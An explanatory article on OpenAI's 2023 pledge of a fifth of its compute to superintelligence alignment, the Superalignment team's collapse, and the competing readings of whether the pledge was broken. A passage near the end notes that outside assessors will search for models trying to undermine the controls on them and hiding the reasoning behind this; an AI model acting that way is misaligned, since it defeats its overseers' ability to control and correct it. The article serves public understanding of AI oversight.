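# OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute to superalignment: what it meant and whether it was broken

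## What OpenAI announced in July 2023 and what happened to the team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new research team to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people act as people intend. It promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem, and gave itself four years to solve it. Ten months later, it dissolved the team. Former members, OpenAI and outside readers have disagreed since then about what the company promised and whether it broke that promise.

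### Compute, and why research teams compete for it

In the AI industry, "compute" means computing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video games that also suit the arithmetic inside AI models. OpenAI needs GPUs to train new models, and a large training run can occupy many of them for months. It needs more to run the finished models, since every ChatGPT answer takes some chip time. Its researchers need them too, because the usual way to find out how a model behaves is to train or run one.

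A GPU used for one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still described compute as limited in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, and he attributed the shortage to how much people want to do with every model. OpenAI therefore rations compute, and it reviews the internal allocation every quarter, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation. A product group can argue for its share by pointing to customers, and a group training the next model can point to the products that will come of it. Researchers who study a danger that does not exist yet have a harder case to make, so a share promised publicly in advance was useful to them.

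### The problem of superintelligence alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. The main technique in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rated highly. It works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human rater could reliably judge whether such code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run.

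Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any person. OpenAI chose the word over the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as smart as a person) because it was aiming for a much higher level of ability. Superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI shortened to "superalignment", is the task of making such a system follow human intent when humans can no longer check its work.

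### The two sentences

The team began as an idea of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the spring of 2023 he talked about endowing a prize, but over several meetings he came to favor a team inside the company. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

OpenAI published the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), on its website under the names of Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Leike had come from the rival laboratory DeepMind in early 2021. The two were to lead the new team together, so they had the most obvious use for the compute pledged in the announcement they signed.

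They stated the pledge twice, in different words. In the opening paragraph, they wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team to solve the problem within four years, and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Later, in a passage about the team, they gave the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and wrote that OpenAI was devoting to it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

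Much of the later dispute comes from the differences between those two sentences. In the first, the four years are the deadline for solving the problem, and the compute goes to "this effort", which can mean the new team or the whole attempt. In the second, the four years are mentioned alongside the compute, which goes to a research problem. Leike and Sutskever called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" and added that they expected "many teams to contribute". They also wrote that the team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce risks such as misuse and disinformation. They did not give a number of chips, a yearly schedule or a procedure for allocating the compute in the post.

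AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a post Leike wrote at the launch, which said that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Farrow and Marantz later put the potential value of that compute at more than a billion dollars. Later that summer, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike told Daniel Filan that the share had to be big enough to show that OpenAI was serious. He said a much bigger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could deliver it while still training state-of-the-art models.

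### What the team was meant to build

Leike and Sutskever wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do the work of their own staff, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align superintelligence. They first had to align this system before they could trust it, and they listed three steps for doing so in the announcement. The team would develop a training method that still worked on tasks too hard for humans to judge, partly by having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. It would then check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

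Leike gave Filan a rough timetable. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy. By mid-2026 that researcher should be mostly finished, leaving the last year to use it on the real problem. He cautioned that if AI progress slowed, there might be no model good enough for the job, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had not proved very useful when the team tried it on alignment research. He said that if the team missed its goal in 2027, it would have to tell the public.

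Because of this plan, the team cared more about compute than about headcount. Leike described its main bet as turning compute into alignment, and he said the 20 percent commitment meant the team would have the compute if the bet worked. The team had about 20 people in the summer of 2023, most of them from OpenAI's previous alignment team. Leike thought it might have 30 by the end of the year and did not expect it to exceed a hundred within the four years. Half of the previous team's mission, aligning the models OpenAI was about to sell, had already moved to other groups and grown into a project of more than a hundred people. The Superalignment team took over the other half, which was to work on alignment problems that had not yet arisen.

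### The first paper

The team published its first paper, by Burns and colleagues, on 14 December 2023. Nobody can yet test how well humans would supervise a superintelligence, which would be more capable than they are, so the researchers had a small AI model supervise a stronger one instead.

They trained the small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave them an estimate of the best it could do. Their measure was the share of the gap that the flawed supervision had closed:

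performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (student's best score − supervisor's score)

Suppose the small model scores 60 percent and the large one could reach 90. If the large model scores 75 after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. A score of 60 would match the small model and recover none of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's system from 2019. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged the large model to make confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80 percent. The results were much poorer for reward modeling, the task of predicting which answers people will prefer. RLHF depends on that task, so the method did worst close to where OpenAI would most want to use it. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably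 scale badly to superhuman models without further work, and they called their own techniques proofs of concept. They also warned that their experiment may be easier than the real problem, because today's large models have read a great deal of human-level work in training, whereas a superhuman model may have no superhuman examples to learn from.

The paper is evidence that the team did serious work, but poor evidence of how much compute it had. Team members said one advantage of the experiment was that researchers could run it with any pair of models, without needing expensive state-of-the-art ones. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

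### From the board crisis to 2027

By the time the paper came out, the team had already lost Sutskever, one of its two leaders. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he "deeply regretted" his part in it, and within days Altman was back and Sutskever was off the board. Sutskever stayed on the payroll until the following May but never went back to work, according to Kahn. Some reports said he led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work. They also said he was the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's share of compute.

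OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in the middle of May 2024. In a friendly farewell message, he said he was confident that the company would make AGI "both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). Leike resigned the same week and publicly criticized the company's priorities. Quartz reports that both men resigned on Tuesday, 14 May, but Kahn dates Leike's announcement to Friday, 17 May. By that Friday, news was out that the team had been disbanded. OpenAI confirmed this and said other research groups would absorb the team's work. It told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other jobs in the company.

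On 22 July 2024, after the team had disbanded, five US senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI still planned to honor the pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that it did, NDTV reported. In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team estimated it had received between one and two percent of the company's compute.

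Four years from the announcement is 5 July 2027, seven months away as of December 2026. On some readings of the pledge, OpenAI therefore still has time to keep it.

Whether OpenAI has already broken the pledge depends on which computing power the 20 percent was a share of, who was entitled to use it (the Superalignment team, anyone at OpenAI working on superintelligence alignment, or everyone working on safety), and when OpenAI owed it (early, in equal yearly portions, or at any time before July 2027). It also depends on whether OpenAI's managers breached the pledge by refusing when the team asked for more GPUs.

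## The view that OpenAI broke its promise

People who think OpenAI broke the pledge read the announcement as a job applicant would have in July 2023. In two sentences of the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduced the team, promised a fifth of its secured compute to "this effort" and invited researchers and engineers to apply. An applicant would have concluded that the team would get the compute. OpenAI let people think so and benefited, since commentators praised the size of the commitment and researchers joined the company or stayed. It dissolved the team after ten months and, according to anonymous accounts, never gave it anything close to a fifth of the compute.

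On this view, there is no need to wait until July 2027 to judge whether OpenAI broke its promise. If OpenAI owed the compute to the Superalignment team, it gave up its last chance to deliver when it disbanded the team in May 2024.

The best documented part of the case is that OpenAI benefited from the pledge. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that it was "a pretty effective retention tool", according to the passage Zvi quotes. Retention mattered because most of the team already worked at OpenAI and could have worked elsewhere. Leike later went to Anthropic, a rival. Farrow and Marantz also report that when he complained about the team's hardware to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

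Zvi finds that answer especially galling because OpenAI had proposed the commitment itself, people acted on it, and nothing changed afterward to make it harder to keep. An unforeseen setback can sometimes excuse a broken promise, but if Murati said what Farrow and Marantz report, she was telling Leike that OpenAI should not have made the promise at all.

### What departing staff said

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the plainest accusation. He was the only team member besides Leike and Sutskever whom OpenAI named in its announcement, which listed him as a contributor. Soon after the two leaders left, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why the team had broken down. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had changed some of its priorities after the board crisis. He then brought up the 20 percent commitment himself, saying it "was how a lot of people were recruited" and that there had been "a decision to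 not keep that commitment".

He did not say who had decided this, when, or how much compute the team had received. He introduced the subject by referring to press reports, so he may have been partly repeating them. He also had a grievance, because OpenAI had fired him that spring. The company told employees that he had leaked information, while he said a major reason was a memo he had written about its weak security. But he was freer to talk than most of his former colleagues. He told Patel that he had turned down close to a million dollars in equity rather than sign the company's exit agreement.

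Leike was more guarded, and did not mention the 20 percent when he explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, and that it should spend much more of its "bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models. In his one sentence about computing power, which Kahn quotes, he wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research.

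Leike was complaining about an occasional shortage of compute. A team that received every GPU it was owed could still run short if its experiments were large enough. His complaint is what one would expect if OpenAI had broken the pledge, but he did not accuse the company of doing so.

Some journalists went further than Leike and accused OpenAI of breaking its promise. The technology news site The Decoder, reporting on his posts, set his complaint next to the 20 percent pledge and added that OpenAI had apparently not kept its promise. *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, a short item The Decoder published later in 2024, presented this inference as something Leike himself had "claimed".

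William Saunders gave the strongest sworn evidence. He worked at OpenAI for three years, on the alignment team and then on the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. Testifying before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that September, he stated that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He did not mention the 20 percent, and "resources" can mean staff or time as well as GPUs.

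In the hearing transcript published in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal reads out Leike's criticisms and asks the witnesses whether they agree. Saunders, who had reported to Leike for much of his time at OpenAI, answered that the company was unprepared for models that could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He also talked about theft of the models and users who trick them into giving forbidden advice, but he did not mention compute in his answer. His testimony is good evidence that the team lacked things it needed, but it does not establish that OpenAI had promised to provide them.

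Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, including when the company made the pledge, testified at the same hearing. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, wrote that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples, neither of which was the pledge. She said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about safety work before the launch of GPT-4o, a later model.

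Toner described how a commitment can fail without anyone deciding to break it. She told the senators that a company has to write the commitment down "in some words", and its managers then make many detailed decisions about how to carry it out. If those managers are also trying to ship products and attract investors, safety teams may not get the resources or influence they need. This fits what former staff have said about the 20 percent, but Toner was speaking about the whole industry and said she did not mean any specific incident at OpenAI.

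Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 employees who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought the others were "individually giving up" as people focused on the subject lost influence. He also used the word "betrayal", but he was referring to OpenAI's opposition to a California AI safety bill and did not mention the compute pledge.

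Sutskever did not complain about compute or anything else in his farewell message, but that proves little. Kahn reported that until that month, OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and was removing it, but while it was in force, former employees had a strong financial reason to say nothing. This also helps explain why so much of the evidence about the team's compute comes from anonymous sources.

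### How people understood the pledge in 2023

The argument for a breach also depends on what people outside the company thought OpenAI was promising. Seven accounts from July and August 2023 give some idea. Four are news stories, in AIwire, The Decoder, Engadget (*OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI*) and the South China Morning Post (*ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, a Reuters report). The other three are commentary. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, explained the pledge in a newsletter that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira discussed it in an opinion piece for The Information, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Rob Wiblin described it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, when introducing an interview with Leike.

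| Account | 20 percent of what | For whom or what |
|---|---|---|
| AIwire | "the compute it has secured to date" | "this pursuit" |
| Engadget | "its currently secured compute power" | "the initiative" |
| The Decoder | "today's secured computing power" | "this goal" |
| South China Morning Post | "the compute power it has secured over the next four years" | "solving this problem" |
| Center for AI Safety | "OpenAI's compute" | the new team |
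| Shapira | "its compute resources" | "its superalignment team" |
| Wiblin | "their computational resources" | a "project" that Leike would oversee |

The news reporters stayed close to OpenAI's text. Three of the four reports limited the pledge to compute the company had already secured. The Reuters report omitted only the words "to date", but without them a reader could think the promised amount would grow as OpenAI bought more chips over the four years. The South China Morning Post's headline went further, describing the mission as using up a fifth of OpenAI's compute power.

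All three commentators dropped the limit. Wiblin said OpenAI would be "giving over 20%" of its computational resources, which a listener could take to mean more than 20 percent. The commentators also tied the compute to Leike's group. The Center for AI Safety described the team as "armed with" a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and Shapira wrote that the company would dedicate the share to the team. The news stories mostly kept OpenAI's vaguer language, which said the compute was for a goal or a problem, and AIwire quoted Leike and Sutskever's statement that they expected many teams to contribute.

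Seven accounts are a small sample, but they depart from OpenAI's wording in two ways. Some writers left out words that OpenAI had included, which made the promise larger. Others concluded that the team would get the compute, which OpenAI had left open. None of the writers suggested in these passages that OpenAI might count safety work on its existing products toward the 20 percent.

The size of the pledge earned OpenAI credit. The Center for AI Safety called it the largest single commitment that any leading AI laboratory or government had made to AI safety research, but added that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had suggested laboratories spend about half their resources on safety. Wiblin thought Leike was running the best resourced attempt anywhere to align superintelligence. Critics objected to the project's purpose and method. Engadget's writer argued that the company was drawing attention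 away from more immediate problems such as misinformation and copyright, and the safety advocate Connor Leahy called the plan fundamentally flawed in the Reuters report.

By the time the team collapsed, the commentators' version had spread to news reporting. The Decoder wrote in July 2023 that the compute would go to "this goal", but in May 2024 it wrote that OpenAI had promised the compute to "the safety team". Kahn correctly noted that the pledge covered the resources OpenAI had at the time, but he also described it as a commitment to give the team 20 percent of the company's computing power. Many people therefore first heard that OpenAI had broken its promise from articles that oversimplified the promise.

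### Whose understanding counts

The argument from audience expectation is that a promise means what its maker led people to expect, even if the maker privately meant something narrower. The eighteenth-century English philosopher William Paley gave the example of a conqueror who promised a besieged garrison that he would shed no blood if it surrendered. The soldiers surrendered, and he buried them alive. Paley held that the conqueror had broken his promise, even though he had kept it literally and in the sense he intended, because he knew what the soldiers had understood.

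Paley's test depends on what the promiser knew about how the other side understood the promise. OpenAI's managers had good reason to know that researchers expected compute for the team. They had placed the pledge between the description of the team and the job openings, and if Leike and Aschenbrenner are right, the company used it to retain and hire people. It is much harder to show that the managers knew the public expected a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, present and future. Leike did write just "20% of compute" in one of his launch posts, but he had opened the same thread by limiting the promise to OpenAI's compute "to date". He and Sutskever had also put the exact wording in the public announcement.

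Courts seldom know what a promiser privately believed, so in contract cases they usually ask what a reasonable person would have understood. If one party wrote the contract and a term has two reasonable meanings, a court may choose the meaning that is worse for the writer. This rule is called *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". The standard example is insurance, where the insurer writes the policy and the customer can only take it or leave it, so courts generally read a vague clause in the customer's favor. The rule gives people who write contracts a reason to be clear and stops them from profiting from ambiguity they created.

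The rule counts against OpenAI because the company alone wrote the pledge. Leike and Sutskever could have written that the compute was for any team working on the problem, or that most of it would come in the fourth year. They left those points open, which let the company benefit from the generous reading in 2023 and remain free to adopt a less generous one later.

However, the rule only helps a court choose between reasonable meanings, and cannot remove clear words. "Secured to date" may leave some doubt about which chips OpenAI had secured, but nobody can reasonably read it as a fifth of everything the company would ever own. Courts also tend to use the rule late, after they have looked at the rest of the document. In this document, OpenAI also said that many teams would contribute, and described the Superalignment team as its "chief basic research bet". Together, those lines more plausibly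 mean that the team would be the main user of the compute than the only one.

A defender of OpenAI can reply that contract law is irrelevant because a public pledge is not a contract. Someone who merely read the announcement gave OpenAI nothing in return and could not sue to enforce it. Researchers who took a job because of the promised compute would have a better argument, since American courts sometimes enforce a promise when a person has reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. But those courts generally require a clear and definite promise, and OpenAI did not specify a number of chips or a delivery date.

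This reply is probably correct about lawsuits, but it does not answer the moral complaint. Someone who offers a friend a lift to the airport and doesn't show up has broken a promise, even though the two had no contract. People who accuse OpenAI are mostly making this kind of complaint. They borrow the rule about drafting because it seems fair to hold a large company to the natural meaning of words it chose alone.

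A defender of OpenAI can add that other people's careless paraphrases do not bind the company. Shapira and Wiblin left out the phrase that limited the pledge, but this does not mean OpenAI promised a fifth of all its compute. This is a good answer to anyone who measures OpenAI's performance against its total computing power today, since the limit was in the text and most news reporters repeated it.

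The same answer is less convincing as a reply to writers who said the team would get the compute. They drew the conclusion that OpenAI's opening paragraph suggested, and they had not overlooked a clear phrase. That conclusion was also the one that mattered to researchers deciding whether to work there.

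## OpenAI's view that the pledge covered safety work across the company

OpenAI says it pledged the compute to safety work anywhere in the company. On this reading, OpenAI could close the Superalignment team and still keep the pledge, and critics are wrong to judge it by the team's share of compute. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave this explanation to five US senators at the end of July 2024. Altman and Brockman had not given it in May, when they replied publicly to Leike's resignation.

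### The replies of May 2024

Altman first responded to Leike on X on 17 May. He agreed that "we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer post, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*.

Altman and Brockman published that post the next day, and Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* gives the full text. They wrote that OpenAI had made the world more aware of the risks of AGI, had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and would have to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They pointed to the Preparedness Framework, the company's 2023 procedure for managing the risks of its most capable models, and said they would accept delays if a model took longer to meet their safety standard. They did not mention the 20 percent pledge, the Superalignment team or compute.

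Leike had complained that his team was short of compute, and Altman and Brockman answered by describing their general strategy. They listed scalable oversight, or AI-assisted checking, among the hard problems that OpenAI had to solve before it could deliver future systems safely. Ten months earlier, Leike and Sutskever had put it in the first step of the Superalignment team's plan. Altman and Brockman described it as part of the ordinary work of building products, which anticipated OpenAI's later argument. Kahn took their post to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe.

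Kahn's article appeared three days after the post. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Neither did Murati or Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, whom his sources had named as involved in refusing the team's requests. If the pledge covered all safety work, OpenAI could have used his request for comment to say that his sources were looking at only one team's budget. Its silence does not prove that it had no such answer, because companies often ignore questions based on anonymous accounts.

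### The exchange with the senators

The senators asked Altman to reply by 13 August. Their letter, which Schatz's office published on its website (U.S. Senate, 2024), has twelve numbered questions on matters such as cybersecurity, exit agreements and outside testing. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting.

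The senators cited the original announcement in a footnote, but their paraphrase left out "secured to date", which made the promise larger. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which made the promise easier to keep. OpenAI could therefore answer a question about safety in general without explaining why it was no longer talking about superintelligence.

OpenAI released several statements on X around this time, and The Decoder suggested that they might be a response to the senators. It listed four subjects, none of which was the compute pledge: a new safety and security committee, the company's five levels of progress toward AGI, the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's changes to employment contracts.

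Kwon replied on 31 July. He wrote that in July 2023 OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", spread over several years. He added that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it.

That answered the senators' first question with a yes, but in the same passage Kwon did not describe any steps, name the teams using the compute, or say how much OpenAI had delivered in the first year. The senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was not honoring the pledge, so by saying that it was, Kwon avoided having to provide one. This was a flaw in their questions, because a company that says it is keeping a numerical promise should be able to give the number.

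Altman posted his own version of the commitment on X on 1 August, which Çıtak (2024) reproduces in *OpenAI evolves from controversial leader to safety advocate*. Altman introduced it with "as we said last july", but his version and Kwon's both differed from what OpenAI said in July 2023.

| | Announcement, 5 July 2023 | Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | Altman's post, 1 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
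| Amount | "20%" | "at least 20 percent" | "at least 20%" |
| Base | "the compute we've secured to date" | "the computing resources we had secured" | "the computing resources" |
| Purpose | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | "AI safety" | "safety efforts" |
| Recipient | "this effort", with the new team as the main research bet and "many teams" contributing | efforts "across our company" | "the entire company" |
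| Period | four years | "a multi-year period" | none given |

The change of purpose matters most. If OpenAI had spent 3 percent of its July 2023 compute on superintelligence alignment and 17 percent on stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice and catching people who misuse it, it would have kept the pledge as Kwon worded it. Under the announcement's wording, only the 3 percent would have counted, because Leike and Sutskever had described safety work on current models as separate from the new effort.

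Kwon's phrase "not just to a specific team" draws attention away from this change in purpose. He was responding to people who thought the compute was only for the Superalignment team, and the original text partly supports him on that point. But a company can let many teams use the compute and still require them all to use it for superintelligence alignment. Kwon also broadened the purpose, and he did not defend that change.

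The words "at least" make the promise sound more generous by making 20 percent a minimum, but they add little to OpenAI's obligation if it can count every kind of safety work toward the total.

Kwon still limited the 20 percent to the compute OpenAI had when it announced the pledge, by using the words "had secured" and referring to the previous July. Altman dropped that limit and wrote only "the computing resources". Taken literally, his wording enlarged the pledge, but he probably did not mean it to, since he presented the sentence as a reminder.

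Both men also removed the deadline. Four years from July 2023 is July 2027, when anyone can ask OpenAI to account for the pledge, but "a multi-year period" could end in 2027 or much later.

News coverage described the pledge even less precisely. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reported that Kwon had said OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of "its computing resources", omitting the limit he had preserved. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported that the company would allocate "up to 20%", although Altman had given 20 percent as a minimum. Çıtak listed the pledge among the steps OpenAI had taken to rebuild trust after the team's collapse, although the pledge was a year old and was one of the reasons for the distrust.

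### The strongest case for OpenAI

The best argument for OpenAI's reading is that getting an alignment method into a finished model takes other teams' compute. A small team can invent a method and try it on small models, but testing it on the company's most capable model requires building it into that model's training, which other teams run on their own GPUs. Leike and Sutskever expected this. Right after they stated the 20 percent for the second time, they wrote that other teams would contribute in ways that ranged "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment".

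If OpenAI counted only the GPUs in the Superalignment team's budget, the company would look worse when other groups adopted the team's methods, because the compute to apply them would come out of those groups' budgets. The count could fall even as the compute going into alignment rose. The previous alignment team's work on current models had already moved to other groups in this way.

OpenAI can also argue that nobody can neatly separate research on superintelligence from research on today's models. Leike and Sutskever themselves wrote in OpenAI's announcement that "we can use today's models to study many of these problems empirically". An experiment that tests whether a current model hides its mistakes from the people checking it may improve the next product and teach researchers something about much more capable systems. A manager could reasonably count the compute it used toward either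 kind of research.

The same reasoning helps OpenAI defend its decision to close the team. Quartz reported that OpenAI planned for other groups to absorb the team's work, and Leike and Sutskever had warned from the start that they expected their research priorities to "evolve substantially". If the researchers continued to work on the same problem in other groups and received the promised compute there, closing the team did not break the pledge.

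This view is a good reply to anyone who says that dissolving the Superalignment team in itself broke the pledge. It also means that a low compute figure for that team is not enough to prove a breach, because other teams may have been using compute on the same problem. But only OpenAI could show that they were, and Kwon did not identify any such team to the senators. If the Superalignment team received as little as its former members say, OpenAI can be on course to meet the pledge only if other groups have used a lot of compute on superintelligence alignment, or if it plans to deliver most of the compute late.

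Kwon's claim that OpenAI "always intended" the pledge to cover the whole company is harder to believe. Farrow and Marantz report that Murati called the commitment unrealistic. If OpenAI's managers had always meant to include everyone's safety work, she could have told Leike that his team had no claim to the full 20 percent. She would also have had less reason to call the pledge unrealistic, because counting the safety work on ChatGPT would have made it much easier to meet. Her reported remark can't establish what Altman or Kwon had in mind in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the explanation OpenAI gave the Senate.

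### What OpenAI has published since

Almost two years after Kwon's letter, OpenAI was still publishing a version of the pledge that contradicted his. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry in an independent database of companies' policies, preserves the text of an OpenAI safety page as of 12 May 2026. On that page, OpenAI said it had set up a Superalignment team to work on aligning superintelligence, "committing 20% of our compute to solving it".

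The team had been gone for two years by then, so OpenAI had most likely forgotten to update the page, and it would be unfair to treat the old paragraph as a new promise. But OpenAI presumably wrote it while the team was active, so its wording suggests how the company described the pledge to the public at the time. The paragraph mentioned the compute in the same sentence as the team and gave superintelligence alignment as the purpose. OpenAI itself left out "secured to date" here, as Shapira and Wiblin had in their paraphrases.

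In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a new system for monitoring the company's most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the system uses compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it monitors. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it was monitoring, so outsiders cannot convert this figure into a share of the company's total.

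OpenAI has also shown that it can report how it divides its GPUs. After early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, it moved the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent and the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures do not show how much compute went to safety, because a safety team and a product team may both use the same class of model. But they make it difficult to argue that OpenAI lacks the records to produce a figure, or that GPU allocation is always too sensitive to discuss.

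### What the outside assessors may examine

In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organizations access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and describes their task as evaluating model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

The assessors' assignments concern model behavior and the quality of OpenAI's tests. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will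 search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the METR and Goodfire assignments. An assessor could complete any of this work without learning how many GPUs each research team receives.

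Employees might still mention it to the assessors, who can talk to the researchers responsible for the work under review. But Apollo Research says it cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

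Altman had promised outside researchers wider access than this, saying he would give them "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but complains that OpenAI announced them without mentioning the promise Altman had made only two months earlier.

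## The view that the wording was too loose to be broken

Some readers think Leike and Sutskever worded the pledge too loosely for anyone to prove a breach, so OpenAI's accusers and its defenders both claim too much. On a literal reading, OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute to a research problem by July 2027, so it still has time to deliver. Skeptics go further and say nobody could ever have checked whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge, because it never set a method for calculating the 20 percent.

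The view that the pledge was too loose to be broken is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of it. On a literal reading, someone can settle the question in July 2027 by comparing the compute OpenAI delivered with the amount it promised. Skeptics expect no answer even then, because nobody has agreed on how to make the comparison.

### A critic who corrected himself

Kwon told the senators that the commitment was never meant for one team alone. A few days later, in August 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, called this "straightforward gaslighting". He admitted that he had not found a fully explicit statement from OpenAI that the compute was for the Superalignment team. But he thought the announcement was clear enough, and as far as he knew, everyone had understood it that way, including people at OpenAI.

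He then published a correction. He had first relied on the announcement's opening paragraph, but the correction quoted the later passage about superintelligence alignment and the many teams that would contribute. He agreed that OpenAI had not promised the compute to the Superalignment team.

This conceded to Kwon the point that had angered Stein-Perlman, but he did not accept the rest of Kwon's letter. He thought the pledge still excluded the work of the post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and the near-term work of the teams that handle the safety of current products and test new models for dangerous abilities. He also accepted that the pledge, read literally, might not require OpenAI to provide any compute before 2027, but he thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by denying the Superalignment team both the compute and a plan for when it would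 arrive.

Stein-Perlman's final position was that OpenAI might have kept the letter of its promise but broken its spirit. That is, it might have done what the words strictly required without serving the purpose that both sides understood the promise to have. A father would do the same if he promised to spend Saturday with his daughter and then sat beside her all day answering work email.

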